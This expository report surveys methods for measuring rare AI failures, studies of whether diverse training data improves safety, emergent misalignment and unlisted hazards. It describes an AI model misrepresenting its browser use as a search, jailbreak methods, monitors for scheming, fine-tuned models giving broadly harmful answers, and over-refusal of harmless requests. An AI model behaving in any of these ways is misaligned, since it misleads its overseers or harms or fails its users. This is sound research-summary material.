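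The same method can make rare failures cheaper to measure. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, drew answers from this unsafe version $q$, and weighted them back to the original model $p$:

$$\hat{P}(\text{harm}) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i),$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if answer $x_i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. The results matched those of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But the method needs access to the model's internals, and it estimates the risk from one prompt at a time.

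A developer with an earlier product can sample real use instead of guessing the shares. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write another. They used the new replies to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. Among types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing test uses prompts that had previously caused trouble and covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For those types, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing test.

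Predicting the size of the rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering may reduce.

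When they saw no failures, they estimated the failure rate as $(K + \tfrac{1}{2})/(N+1)$, where $K$ is the number of failures and $N$ the number of tests. For no failures in 1,200 tests, this gives 0.04%. That figure is a best guess for comparing forecasts, so a safety case should still quote the upper limit of 0.25%.

Severity has to be considered separately, because even a correct overall failure rate counts every failure equally. In a million conversations at the rates above, the chatbot would fail on 9,900 medical questions and 2,000 poisoning requests. Halving the poisoning failures would lower the overall rate only from 1.19% to 1.09%. The team could multiply each failure by a severity score, but then it would have to decide how many missing medical warnings are as bad as one usable poison recipe. It can avoid that comparison by setting a separate limit for each severe harm.

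The team can then work backwards to the number of tests. If the chatbot receives 10,000 disguised poisoning requests a day and the team will accept at most one usable recipe a month, the failure rate must be below 1 in 300,000. Showing that would take about 900,000 independent prompts with no failures.

### Harms too rare to test for

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, they would have to cover

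$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. If engineers changed the software in that time, they would also have to argue that the earlier miles still counted.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had made a more general argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Some aircraft systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Suppose that a system has run for $t$ hours without failing and that the assessor began with no reason to favour any failure rate. The chance that it runs for another $s$ hours without failing is then

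$$\frac{t}{t+s},$$

which is one half when $s = t$. A year of perfect operation therefore gives even odds of another perfect year, and evidence for a billion hours takes something like a billion hours of testing, or more than 100,000 years. They also considered good engineering practice, models of how reliability grows as engineers fix faults, and calculations from a system's structure. Combining these with testing helped, but not enough to close the gap.

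Language models have the same difficulty with severe harms. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its simulations at about one occurrence in 200,000 messages. It recommends targeted tests and red-teaming for rarer failures, though these don't measure how often a failure will happen.

### Starting from prior confidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before the final test, and they can use Bayesian statistics to take that into account. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) contrasts RAND's calculation with a Bayesian one, in which the assessor starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that when a test finds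 few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* limits this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give a formula that we can apply to the chatbot. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that its failure rate is at most 0.01% and wants to be 95% confident that it is at most 0.1%. The least favourable prior puts 90% on a rate of exactly 0.01% and 10% on a rate just above 0.1%. After $n$ tests with no failures, the assessor's confidence is

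$$\frac{0.9\,(1-0.0001)^n}{0.9\,(1-0.0001)^n + 0.1\,(1-0.001)^n}.$$

This reaches 95% after about 830 tests, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three. But an assessor who starts with only 50% confidence needs about 3,270, so the reduction in tests comes entirely from the higher starting confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that high prior confidence could make road testing self-driving cars feasible. The safety case then needs separate evidence for that confidence.

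Salako and Muhammad also show that the method can go badly wrong, giving more confidence in a system when records don't distinguish between types of failure. Their example is a monitor that makes a self-driving car intervene when it detects danger. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Suppose it fails once, and the assessor has not ruled out that a good monitor would almost never fail in that way. If the record shows the type of failure, the worst-case confidence falls to zero and no number of later successes restores it, whereas a finite number is enough if the record shows only that a failure occurred. An assessor can keep the confidence from falling to zero by justifying a minimum rate for each type of failure in a good monitor.

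These calculations assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Muhammad accept that this is only roughly true of a car's successive decisions. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for dependence by treating the chance of a failure right after another failure as a separate unknown.

### Forecasting rare failures from smaller tests

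A test with no failures can still help predict them, because some prompts come closer to causing a failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to predict how likely the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set is to produce a harmful behaviour. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability $p$ that the model produces the behaviour and convert it to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are, and extend it to forecast the highest score in the larger set.

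Suppose that one prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a poison recipe, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. If $p$ is the worst prompt's chance, then on a straight line $-\ln p$ shrinks by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then have a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts, with one answer each, would probably find no failures.

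Jones and colleagues checked the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time. Most experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence, so they could miss the same instructions worded differently.

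The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, but its forecasts can fail even when they do. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that a kind of prompt can be common enough to appear in use but too rare to appear in the test. If that kind is also the most dangerous, the line describes only the less dangerous prompts.

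They demonstrated this with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while one of 891 usually contained at least one. To fix this, they trained the model so that its worst failures fell closer to the line, which reduced the forecast's squared error in the game about 60-fold. They tested the fix only on new examples of the kinds of prompt used in training, so it may not help with kinds left out of training.

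Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts of the worst case on "unseen" prompts. They randomly split the 7,725 rewordings of their 309 questions, using 30% to make the forecasts and 70% to check them, so nearly every question would have had versions in both groups. The result is good evidence about new wordings of known questions, but much weaker evidence about new questions.

Some researchers compare models by the shape of the tail, meaning how quickly harmful outputs become rarer as they become more extreme. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) tested this on four models with a public set of prompts that tend to produce toxic text. After checks for small samples, limits in the scoring scale and convenient choices of threshold, tail shape separated the models no better than average toxicity and the average of the worst tenth of scores. Without those checks,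 each of the three problems would have produced a publishable false result.

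## Does more diverse training data make a model safer?

More diverse training data sometimes makes a model safer. Training on more kinds of harm usually helps with the harms added to the data, but there is little evidence that it helps with harms still missing from it. Mixing data sources can also make a model worse, as a large study of medical images shows. For language models, most of the evidence comes from single studies of fairly small models.

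People who build safety datasets often assume that variety helps. Diversity is the first principle of *STAR-1* (2025), a set of 1,000 safety-training examples, because earlier research had found that varied data helped models with unfamiliar tasks. The assumption is hard to test because a varied dataset is usually also larger than a narrow one, and more likely to contain examples similar to those in the test.

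### Telling the effects apart

Suppose a team wants its chatbot to refuse disguised requests for poison recipes. The team trains four copies of the model, each on a different set of harmful requests with safe answers, then tests all four on the same requests for poison recipes.

| Training set | Examples | Harms in it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | Fraud |
| B | 4,000 | Fraud |
| C | 4,000 | Fraud, weapons, hate, self-harm |
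| D | 4,000 | Fraud, weapons, hate, poisoning |

Comparing A with B shows the effect of more data. Comparing B with C shows the effect of more kinds of data, because the total stays at 4,000 while the number of harms rises from one to four. Comparing C with D shows the effect of data closer to the conditions of use. Comparing only A with D mixes all three effects, so a team might credit diversity with an improvement that came from the poisoning examples.

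Even the comparison between B and C needs some care. Set C has only 1,000 fraud requests, so the model may get worse at refusing fraud, and the team should test for that. Requests about weapons may also resemble requests about poison, which would make C closer to the test as well as more varied. The team can reduce this problem by repeating the comparison with different harms. It also needs several training runs for each set, because two runs on the same data can give different results. The test should include harmless questions too, because a chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect score on poisoning.

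### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers first studied this question closely with image classifiers. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million web images and their captions. Most earlier classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Their accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a newer test set built to resemble the original, while CLIP's fell by 6.

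Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause. They used a measure called *effective robustness*:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)).$$

Here $\beta$ is the accuracy on the new test expected of an ordinary ImageNet model with the same accuracy on the old test. If ordinary models that score 75% on ImageNet score 63% on the new test, a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the new test has an effective robustness of 6 points.

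Earlier research had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged, which ruled out dataset size as the explanation for CLIP's robustness. To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained some models with the text and others with the usual labels. The captions made no difference to robustness. They also turned 15 million captioned web images into an ordinary labelled dataset by searching the captions for object names. A classifier trained on this dataset, with no language model, performed about as well as one trained by CLIP's method on the same images. They concluded that CLIP was robust because its training images were more diverse.

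The experiments are good evidence that the source of the images matters, but they don't isolate the effect of having more kinds of images. Web images differ from ImageNet in many ways, and they may include more pictures like those in the tests, since some tests consist of sketches and artworks. Nguyen and colleagues (2022) reported that mixing sources could dilute robustness. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

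In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) directly tested the effect of mixing data sources, using chest X-rays from four hospitals. They trained one model to recognise a condition such as pneumonia using images from one hospital, trained another using images from that hospital and a second, and tested both models on images from both hospitals. They scored each model by its *worst-group accuracy*, which is its lowest accuracy across four groups: patients with and without the condition at each of the two hospitals.

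Compton and colleagues tested every pair of hospitals with nine diagnostic labels, for a total of 108 settings. Adding images from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of the settings, and in 51% when the researchers discarded images at random to keep the total the same. This is surprising because the test also included the second hospital, so adding its images made the training data both more varied and closer to the conditions of use.

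The researchers blame a *spurious correlation*, a pattern in the data that helps a model guess the answer but has no real connection with it. For example, 26% of one hospital's images showed edema, a build-up of fluid, compared with 1% at another. X-rays also carry traces of the hospital's equipment and procedures, so a model trained on both hospitals can learn to guess edema when an image looks like it came from the first. This shortcut helps on average, but it makes errors more likely for patients without edema at the first hospital and patients with edema at the second. In 37 of the 47 settings that got worse, accuracy rose for the groups that such a shortcut would get right and fell for those it would get wrong, which fits the explanation well.

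Adding data from a second hospital nearly always helped with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but often hurt with pneumonia, which is harder to see on an X-ray. A model may rely more on the shortcut when the real signs are faint. Discarding images until both hospitals had the same rate of disease helped in some cases, but in others, models trained on the balanced data did worse than those trained on either the single hospital's data or the unbalanced data from both. The pneumonia models had a median worst-group accuracy of only 16% to begin with, so the share of settings that got worse might be different for models good enough to use.

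The road-scene classifier could develop the same fault. Suppose its team has too few images of rain at night and buys footage from a supplier who films only busy crossings. The new images add variety, but the classifier may learn to predict a pedestrian whenever an image looks like it came from the supplier's camera. The team can check for this risk before training by comparing the share of each source's images that contain pedestrians. After training, it should report results separately for each source's images with and without pedestrians.

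### Does training on some harms help with others?

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, tested whether models refuse requests involving harms not covered in training. They started with 2,949 dangerous requests and disguised them with *jailbreaks*, wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. They trained on six groups of topics, including cybercrime and hate, and tested on three others: illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crimes, and health. The test jailbreaks were also absent from training.

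They trained four chat models with *direct preference optimisation*, which shows a model a request with one preferred and one rejected answer. Training on all the available examples reduced the rate of successful attacks by 10% to 30%, and for most models, most of that reduction came from the first 2,000 examples. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports a similar plateau with a different method. In most settings, training on a quarter to a half of the attack examples made the models about as safe as training on the full set.

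Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues then varied the number of topics from one to six and the number of jailbreak styles from one to twelve. More variety lowered the success rate in some cases, but not significantly, and the amount of data had a stronger effect. If the sets with more topics were also larger, the extra data should have exaggerated the benefit of variety, so the small effect suggests that variety helped little whether or not they were larger.

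A second study seems to contradict this. In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on sets of harmful requests with safe answers, varying one property at a time. The sets for comparing wording had 3,000 examples each, and those for comparing jailbreaks used the same underlying requests. The table gives the share of attacks that produced an extremely harmful answer, averaged over seven tests.

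| What varies | No safety training | Narrow training sets | Varied training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 27% | 19% and 19% | 12% |
| Type of jailbreak | 37% | 24% and 20% | 10% |

The result for wording is good evidence that variety helps, because the sets were the same size. The result for jailbreaks is harder to interpret. One of the seven tests disguised its requests by giving the model a persona to play. The varied set included this trick and the narrow ones didn't, so closeness to the test explains why the attacks succeeded 9% of the time against the model trained on the varied set and 49% and 36% of the time against the others. But closeness can't explain why requests rewritten in the past tense succeeded less often against the model trained on the varied set (3%) than against the one trained on a set made up entirely of past-tense requests (12%). Variety may be the reason, or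 the varied set may have contained harder examples, because Wu and colleagues added a disguised request to it only if the disguise had worked on the model. Translation into less common languages was one of the six types of jailbreak, so the experiment doesn't show what adding more languages alone would do.

Wu and colleagues also compared training on two categories of harm with training on fourteen. The model trained on two did somewhat better on those two and worse on the other twelve. But the wider training set contained all fourteen harms in the test, so this comparison is like the one between C and D in the chatbot example. It shows that training on a harm helps with that harm. The contradiction with Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, who tested on unseen topics, is therefore smaller than it looks. Wu and colleagues also started with a model that had no safety training, while the chat models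 in the other study had less left to learn.

Results are also mixed for *guard models*, separate classifiers that check a chatbot's conversations for problems. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), more diverse training data consistently helped guard models detect scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden aim, even though the data included no examples of it. For some other types of failure missing from the training data, more diversity made no difference or made detection worse.

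*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) offers one possible reason for the partial transfer. The activity in a language model associated with refusing is very similar across categories of harm, while the activity associated with recognising harm differs more. A chatbot might therefore learn how to refuse from examples of almost any harm, but need examples of poisoning to recognise a disguised poisoning request.

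More diverse data does not always make a model safer. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) presents a method that uses safety examples to stop later training from undoing a model's refusals. An example about one specific harm gave incomplete protection against others, but a single general example worked about as well as a batch of 64 examples covering many harms.

### Which kinds matter?

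Companies often adapt a finished model by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on their own data. This can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests even when the new data are harmless, so developers add safety examples. In *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on 10,000 instructions that asked for lists or for poems. They added 50 safety examples each time, all in one of six styles. Only examples in the same style as the new data fully preserved the model's safety, and the difference was clearest for poems. A team that fine-tunes its chatbot to write poems should therefore include harmful requests for poems in its safety examples.

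One kind of data can also matter far more than its share of the list suggests. *HyperSafe* (2026), a method for restoring safety to fine-tuned models, uses training data from 18 domains. The paper removes one group of domains at a time and measures how often the protected model gives harmful answers.

| Data removed | Domains left | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0.05% |
| Dialogue and chat | 16 | 0.05% |
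| Maths and code | 15 | 0.08% |
| Questions and reading | 15 | 0.15% |
| Instruction-following | 12 | 4.88% |

Removing the instruction-following data took out the most domains, so having fewer domains may explain some of the damage. But this removal raised the rate almost a hundredfold, while removing three domains of another kind barely changed it. The team could not have learned which group to keep by counting domains alone. Accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed about the same throughout, so measuring it would not have revealed the damage either.

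### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can also teach a model *over-refusal*, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. For example, a parent might ask the chatbot which garden plants are poisonous and get no answer. This can itself be a safety failure if the parent's child has just eaten a berry.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested their models on harmless prompts that sound toxic. In the main experiments, refusal rates barely changed for most models, but the rate for Llama-3.1-70B, which became the safest of the four, rose to over 20% with nearly 4,000 training examples. In a further experiment with 50,000 examples, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of the harmless prompts and 70% of an especially difficult subset, while the largest Qwen model hardly changed. The larger training sets included requests from additional sources, so the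 rise can't be attributed to quantity alone.

The loss of general ability also depended on the model. Scores on multiple-choice tests stayed steady in the main experiments, but Llama-3.1-70B's open-ended answers matched the reference answers much less closely. Since that measure counts shared words, the drop may partly reflect a change in style. With 100,000 examples, the largest Qwen model lost about 10% on the multiple-choice suite.

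An obvious remedy is to include harmless requests that look like attacks. If every training request that mentions poison gets a refusal, the model can learn to refuse any request containing the word, much as the classifier in the earlier example could learn that a bright picture means a pedestrian. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a training set that alternates harmful requests with harmless ones that look like jailbreaks. Its evaluation uses three sets of harmful prompts and three that check for over-refusal, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. However, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing safe requests into this kind of training. Whether mixing helps may depend on the training method and on how closely the harmless requests resemble the harmful ones, so a team should try its own mixture and measure both how often the model answers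 harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

Some apparent losses of safety are really losses of ability. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter even when asked for help with a crime. Llama Guard 3, a model that labels answers as safe or unsafe, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The apparent effect of fine-tuning also depended on the choice of questions and judge. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used the same judge, but found that it agreed with people 78% of the time, slightly more often than the people agreed with one another. Small differences in measured safety between training sets are therefore weak evidence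 until a second judge confirms them.

### Reducing one risk can increase another

Retraining the chatbot to refuse requests about poison may also make it more likely to reveal private information, which its team would find only by checking. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) studied 32 models with defences against harmful answers, bias or privacy leaks, and measured how each defence affected the risks it was not meant to reduce. Some defences trained the model on new examples, while others erased knowledge or edited its internal workings, so the results apply to safety measures in general and don't isolate the effect of diverse data.

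Of 166 comparisons, 77.1% showed a statistically significant change in another risk. In the 18 models to which Meng and colleagues applied defenses, 42 changes were for the worse and 37 for the better. In 14 models that other researchers released, 41 were for the worse and 8 for the better.

Any extra training might change a model's behaviour. As a control, the researchers took four of the cases that got worse and trained the original models on school maths problems instead, for the same number of steps. The table shows the relative change in the other risk.

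| Model | Defence against | Other risk | After the defence | After maths training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Privacy leaks | Helping with misuse | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Bias | Poor judgement about privacy | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Bias | Poor judgement about privacy | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Bias | Helping with misuse | +56.3% | +19.9% |

In these four cases, the defences did more damage than ordinary training. The overall figure of 77.1% is less impressive than it sounds, because it includes some very small changes, such as a 1.86% drop in one measure of bias. The significance test also used five sets of answers from the same trained model, so it doesn't show whether retraining would produce the change again.

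The results also depended on the type of test. One defence made Llama-3.2-1B 31.4% less likely to comply with direct requests for private information, but the model leaked 13.0% more real email addresses from its training data when testers tried to extract them. Testing only with direct requests would have shown just the improvement. After each round of safety training, a team should therefore repeat its tests for every identified risk, using more than one type of test for each.

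### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can change its behaviour on other subjects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security holes. The models then gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. The effect didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational.

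Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even some harmless data, such as statements of aesthetic preference. The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions asked. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that, in the original study, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% for a set of 48.

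Nadaf tested two explanations for why training a model on bad answers in one subject can make it misaligned in others. The first is that the model infers from the bad answers what kind of author to imitate, and a reckless author gives bad answers on every subject. The second is that training happens to alter parts of the model that also serve unrelated tasks. To compare them, Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four domains. The first explanation predicts more misalignment, because bad advice on four subjects is stronger evidence of a reckless author, while the second predicts that spreading the data will dilute the effect. The more diverse data produced more misalignment, probably because it strengthened the one lesson that all the examples had in common.

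He also found that, before any fine-tuning, the model already has a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking this pattern throughout training cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. The model also failed to learn the narrow task, however, so blocking the pattern isn't a practical remedy. All of these results come from a single model with 14 billion parameters, on which the original contrast didn't reappear. Insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%.

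Others have found the effect fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), seemingly minor properties of the training data changed the results considerably. Misaligned models appeared to recover after a few good examples, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Part of the variation comes from the model itself. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could use a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

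In the broadest test so far, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets known to cause broad misalignment. They then asked the models 3,202 questions about eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and help with weapons, leaving out questions on the same subject as the training data. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment. This is strong evidence that the bad answers caused the misalignment, although they trained each model only once on each dataset. They consider it unresolved why the changes are so broad, because researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data.

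As with other safety averages, models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. If a chatbot's maker fine-tunes it on car-repair advice that is sometimes dangerously wrong, testing it on car repair won't show whether it now helps poisoners or insults its users. The maker has to test for every category of harm, and even that may not be enough, since some remedies only hide the misalignment until a particular context triggers it.

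## What about risks nobody has identified?

A dataset can contain every condition on a team's list and still lack the one that causes an accident, because nobody thought to list it. A coverage score can't reveal the omission, since it only compares the data with the list. Engineers can search test results for unlisted problems and estimate how often new ones will turn up, but some problems will appear only when the system is in use.

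Unidentified risks matter more when nobody is driving. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that industry safety standards focus on identified hazards and assume a person supervises the vehicle. That person can slow down for something no engineer foresaw, but a driverless car has to handle it without human help.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

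ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The table gives invented examples for the road-scene classifier. (Those in the bottom row stop being unknown once somebody writes them down.)

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
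| Known | A pedestrian at noon, whom the classifier detects reliably | A pedestrian in night rain, whom it often misses |
| Unknown | A person carrying a surfboard, whom it would detect | A person carrying a large mirror, whom it would miss |

Known hazardous scenarios are "Area 2" in ISO's draft of the standard (2021). Developers test how the sensors, the planning software and the vehicle's controls handle them, then evaluate the remaining risk. If the risk is too high, they can change the system, restrict where it operates or have it hand control to a driver.

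Unknown hazardous scenarios are called "Area 3". Nobody can write a test for each of them, so developers have to evaluate their combined risk. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* summarises the goal as making the chance of meeting further unknown, unsafe scenarios "sufficiently low". The developer uses traffic statistics to choose the criterion, which might be one accident per so many kilometres.

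ISO's examples of suitable tests include long-term driving, test tracks and simulation. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that test tracks and simulations cover only what somebody has thought of (Koopman 2018, *Software Risk and Autonomy*). Driving on public roads doesn't have this limit, but it is expensive and can endanger people.

The specification may also have gaps that nobody knows about. ISO (2022) gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the specification omits, so the system can't handle it.

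### A dangerous group behind a good average

Sometimes the unlisted condition is already in the dataset, hidden inside a broader category. In *hidden stratification*, one label covers several distinct groups, nobody has recorded which group each item belongs to, and the model does badly on one of them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect in X-rays.

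Their most worrying example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. The researchers took an existing model trained on CXR14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist looked through its mistakes and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. He then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set by whether they showed a drain.

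The table gives the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Pneumothorax images | AUC | Share of positive predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | Not reported |
| With a chest drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain (20% of cases) | 0.77 | 60% |

Patients with a drain have already had treatment, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The model therefore did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, and the overall score did not show this because most test cases were easy. Counting pneumothorax images would not have revealed the problem either.

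Auditing mistakes in this way works only if the auditor recognises the pattern, and a rare group may produce too few mistakes to form one. A specialist can instead divide the category into finer groups before testing. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures. The model found only 91.1% of fractures through the neck of the thigh bone, which were 13% of all fractures but accounted for about 7 of its 12 misses. This approach can still miss any group the specialist doesn't think of.

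The researchers also tried an automatic search, using a clustering program to group images of one condition by the model's internal features. They then compared a cluster that had many errors with one that had few. For pneumothorax, 84% of the images in the low-error cluster showed chest drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster, so a reviewer would probably have spotted the cause. But the same search failed on X-rays of bones and joints. The model made fewer errors on images with metal implants, yet these made up 26% of one cluster and 29% of the other.

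Later methods also search for clusters of mistakes, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that they can miss some. Training tends to make a network ignore variation that seems irrelevant to its answer, such as differences in how a machine took the image. If the network's embeddings leave out this variation, a program can't use them to group the images by it, even when the variation affects accuracy. Methods that flag unusual inputs catch obvious outliers but can also miss these subtle differences.

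Methods that train a model to do better on its worst group generally need somebody to define the groups, at least approximately. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) presents CAPRA, a method that tries to find the groups when the patient or scanner records needed to define them are missing. But even a perfect search would find only groups that are present in the data. If the classifier's test set has no wheelchair users, the search can't show whether the classifier makes mistakes on them.

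### Estimating how much is missing

Statisticians can estimate how often something new will turn up without knowing what it will be. The usual method is the *Good–Turing estimate*. According to *STADS* (2018), Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War.

Suppose test cars record 1,000 unusual events, such as debris, loose animals and strange vehicles, and engineers sort them by kind. Forty of the events are the only one of their kind. Each of those 40, and none of the rest, would have been new to someone who had seen the other 999. The chance that the next event is of a new kind is therefore about 40/1,000, or 4%.

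To derive this properly, let $p_x$ be the probability that an event is of kind $x$, and suppose that there are $n$ independent events. All of them miss kind $x$ with probability $(1-p_x)^n$, so the expected probability of all the unseen kinds, $M_0$, is

$$E[M_0] = \sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^n.$$

Kind $x$ appears exactly once with probability $n p_x(1-p_x)^{n-1}$. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, then

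$$\frac{E[f_1]}{n} = \sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^{n-1}.$$

The two sums differ only by one in the exponent, so on average $f_1/n$ is slightly too high, but by less than $1/n$, or 0.1 percentage points for 1,000 events. Chance has a larger effect, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about $0.62/n$, which means a typical error of 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 events.

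The 4% is the chance of a new kind of event, and many new kinds will be harmless. If the car handled all 1,000 events correctly, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on its failure rate for such events, including kinds nobody has listed. The Good–Turing estimate also helps the team judge whether further driving will keep producing kinds of events they have never seen.

The estimate assumes independent events, so engineers should count encounters rather than frames. If a car follows a cyclist towing a boat for 30 frames and each frame counts as an event, this kind of event no longer counts as seen once, and the estimate falls. Events can also affect many cars together, as when a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights. In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman points out that even if 98% of the vehicles respond correctly, a fleet of 1,000 will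 have trouble with many cars at once (here, 20).

Conditions must also stay the same, so an estimate from summer driving doesn't apply to winter. And people have to agree on what counts as a kind. A llama in the road after a dog is a new kind if each species counts separately, but not if all animals count as one kind.

*Blind-Spot Mass* estimates the share of real use that falls in conditions with too few examples, and shows how much the choice of conditions matters. It divided recordings from wearable motion sensors first into 14 activities, then into 44 conditions using the sensor's tilt, and then into 78 using the intensity of movement. The estimated share rose each time, although the data stayed the same.

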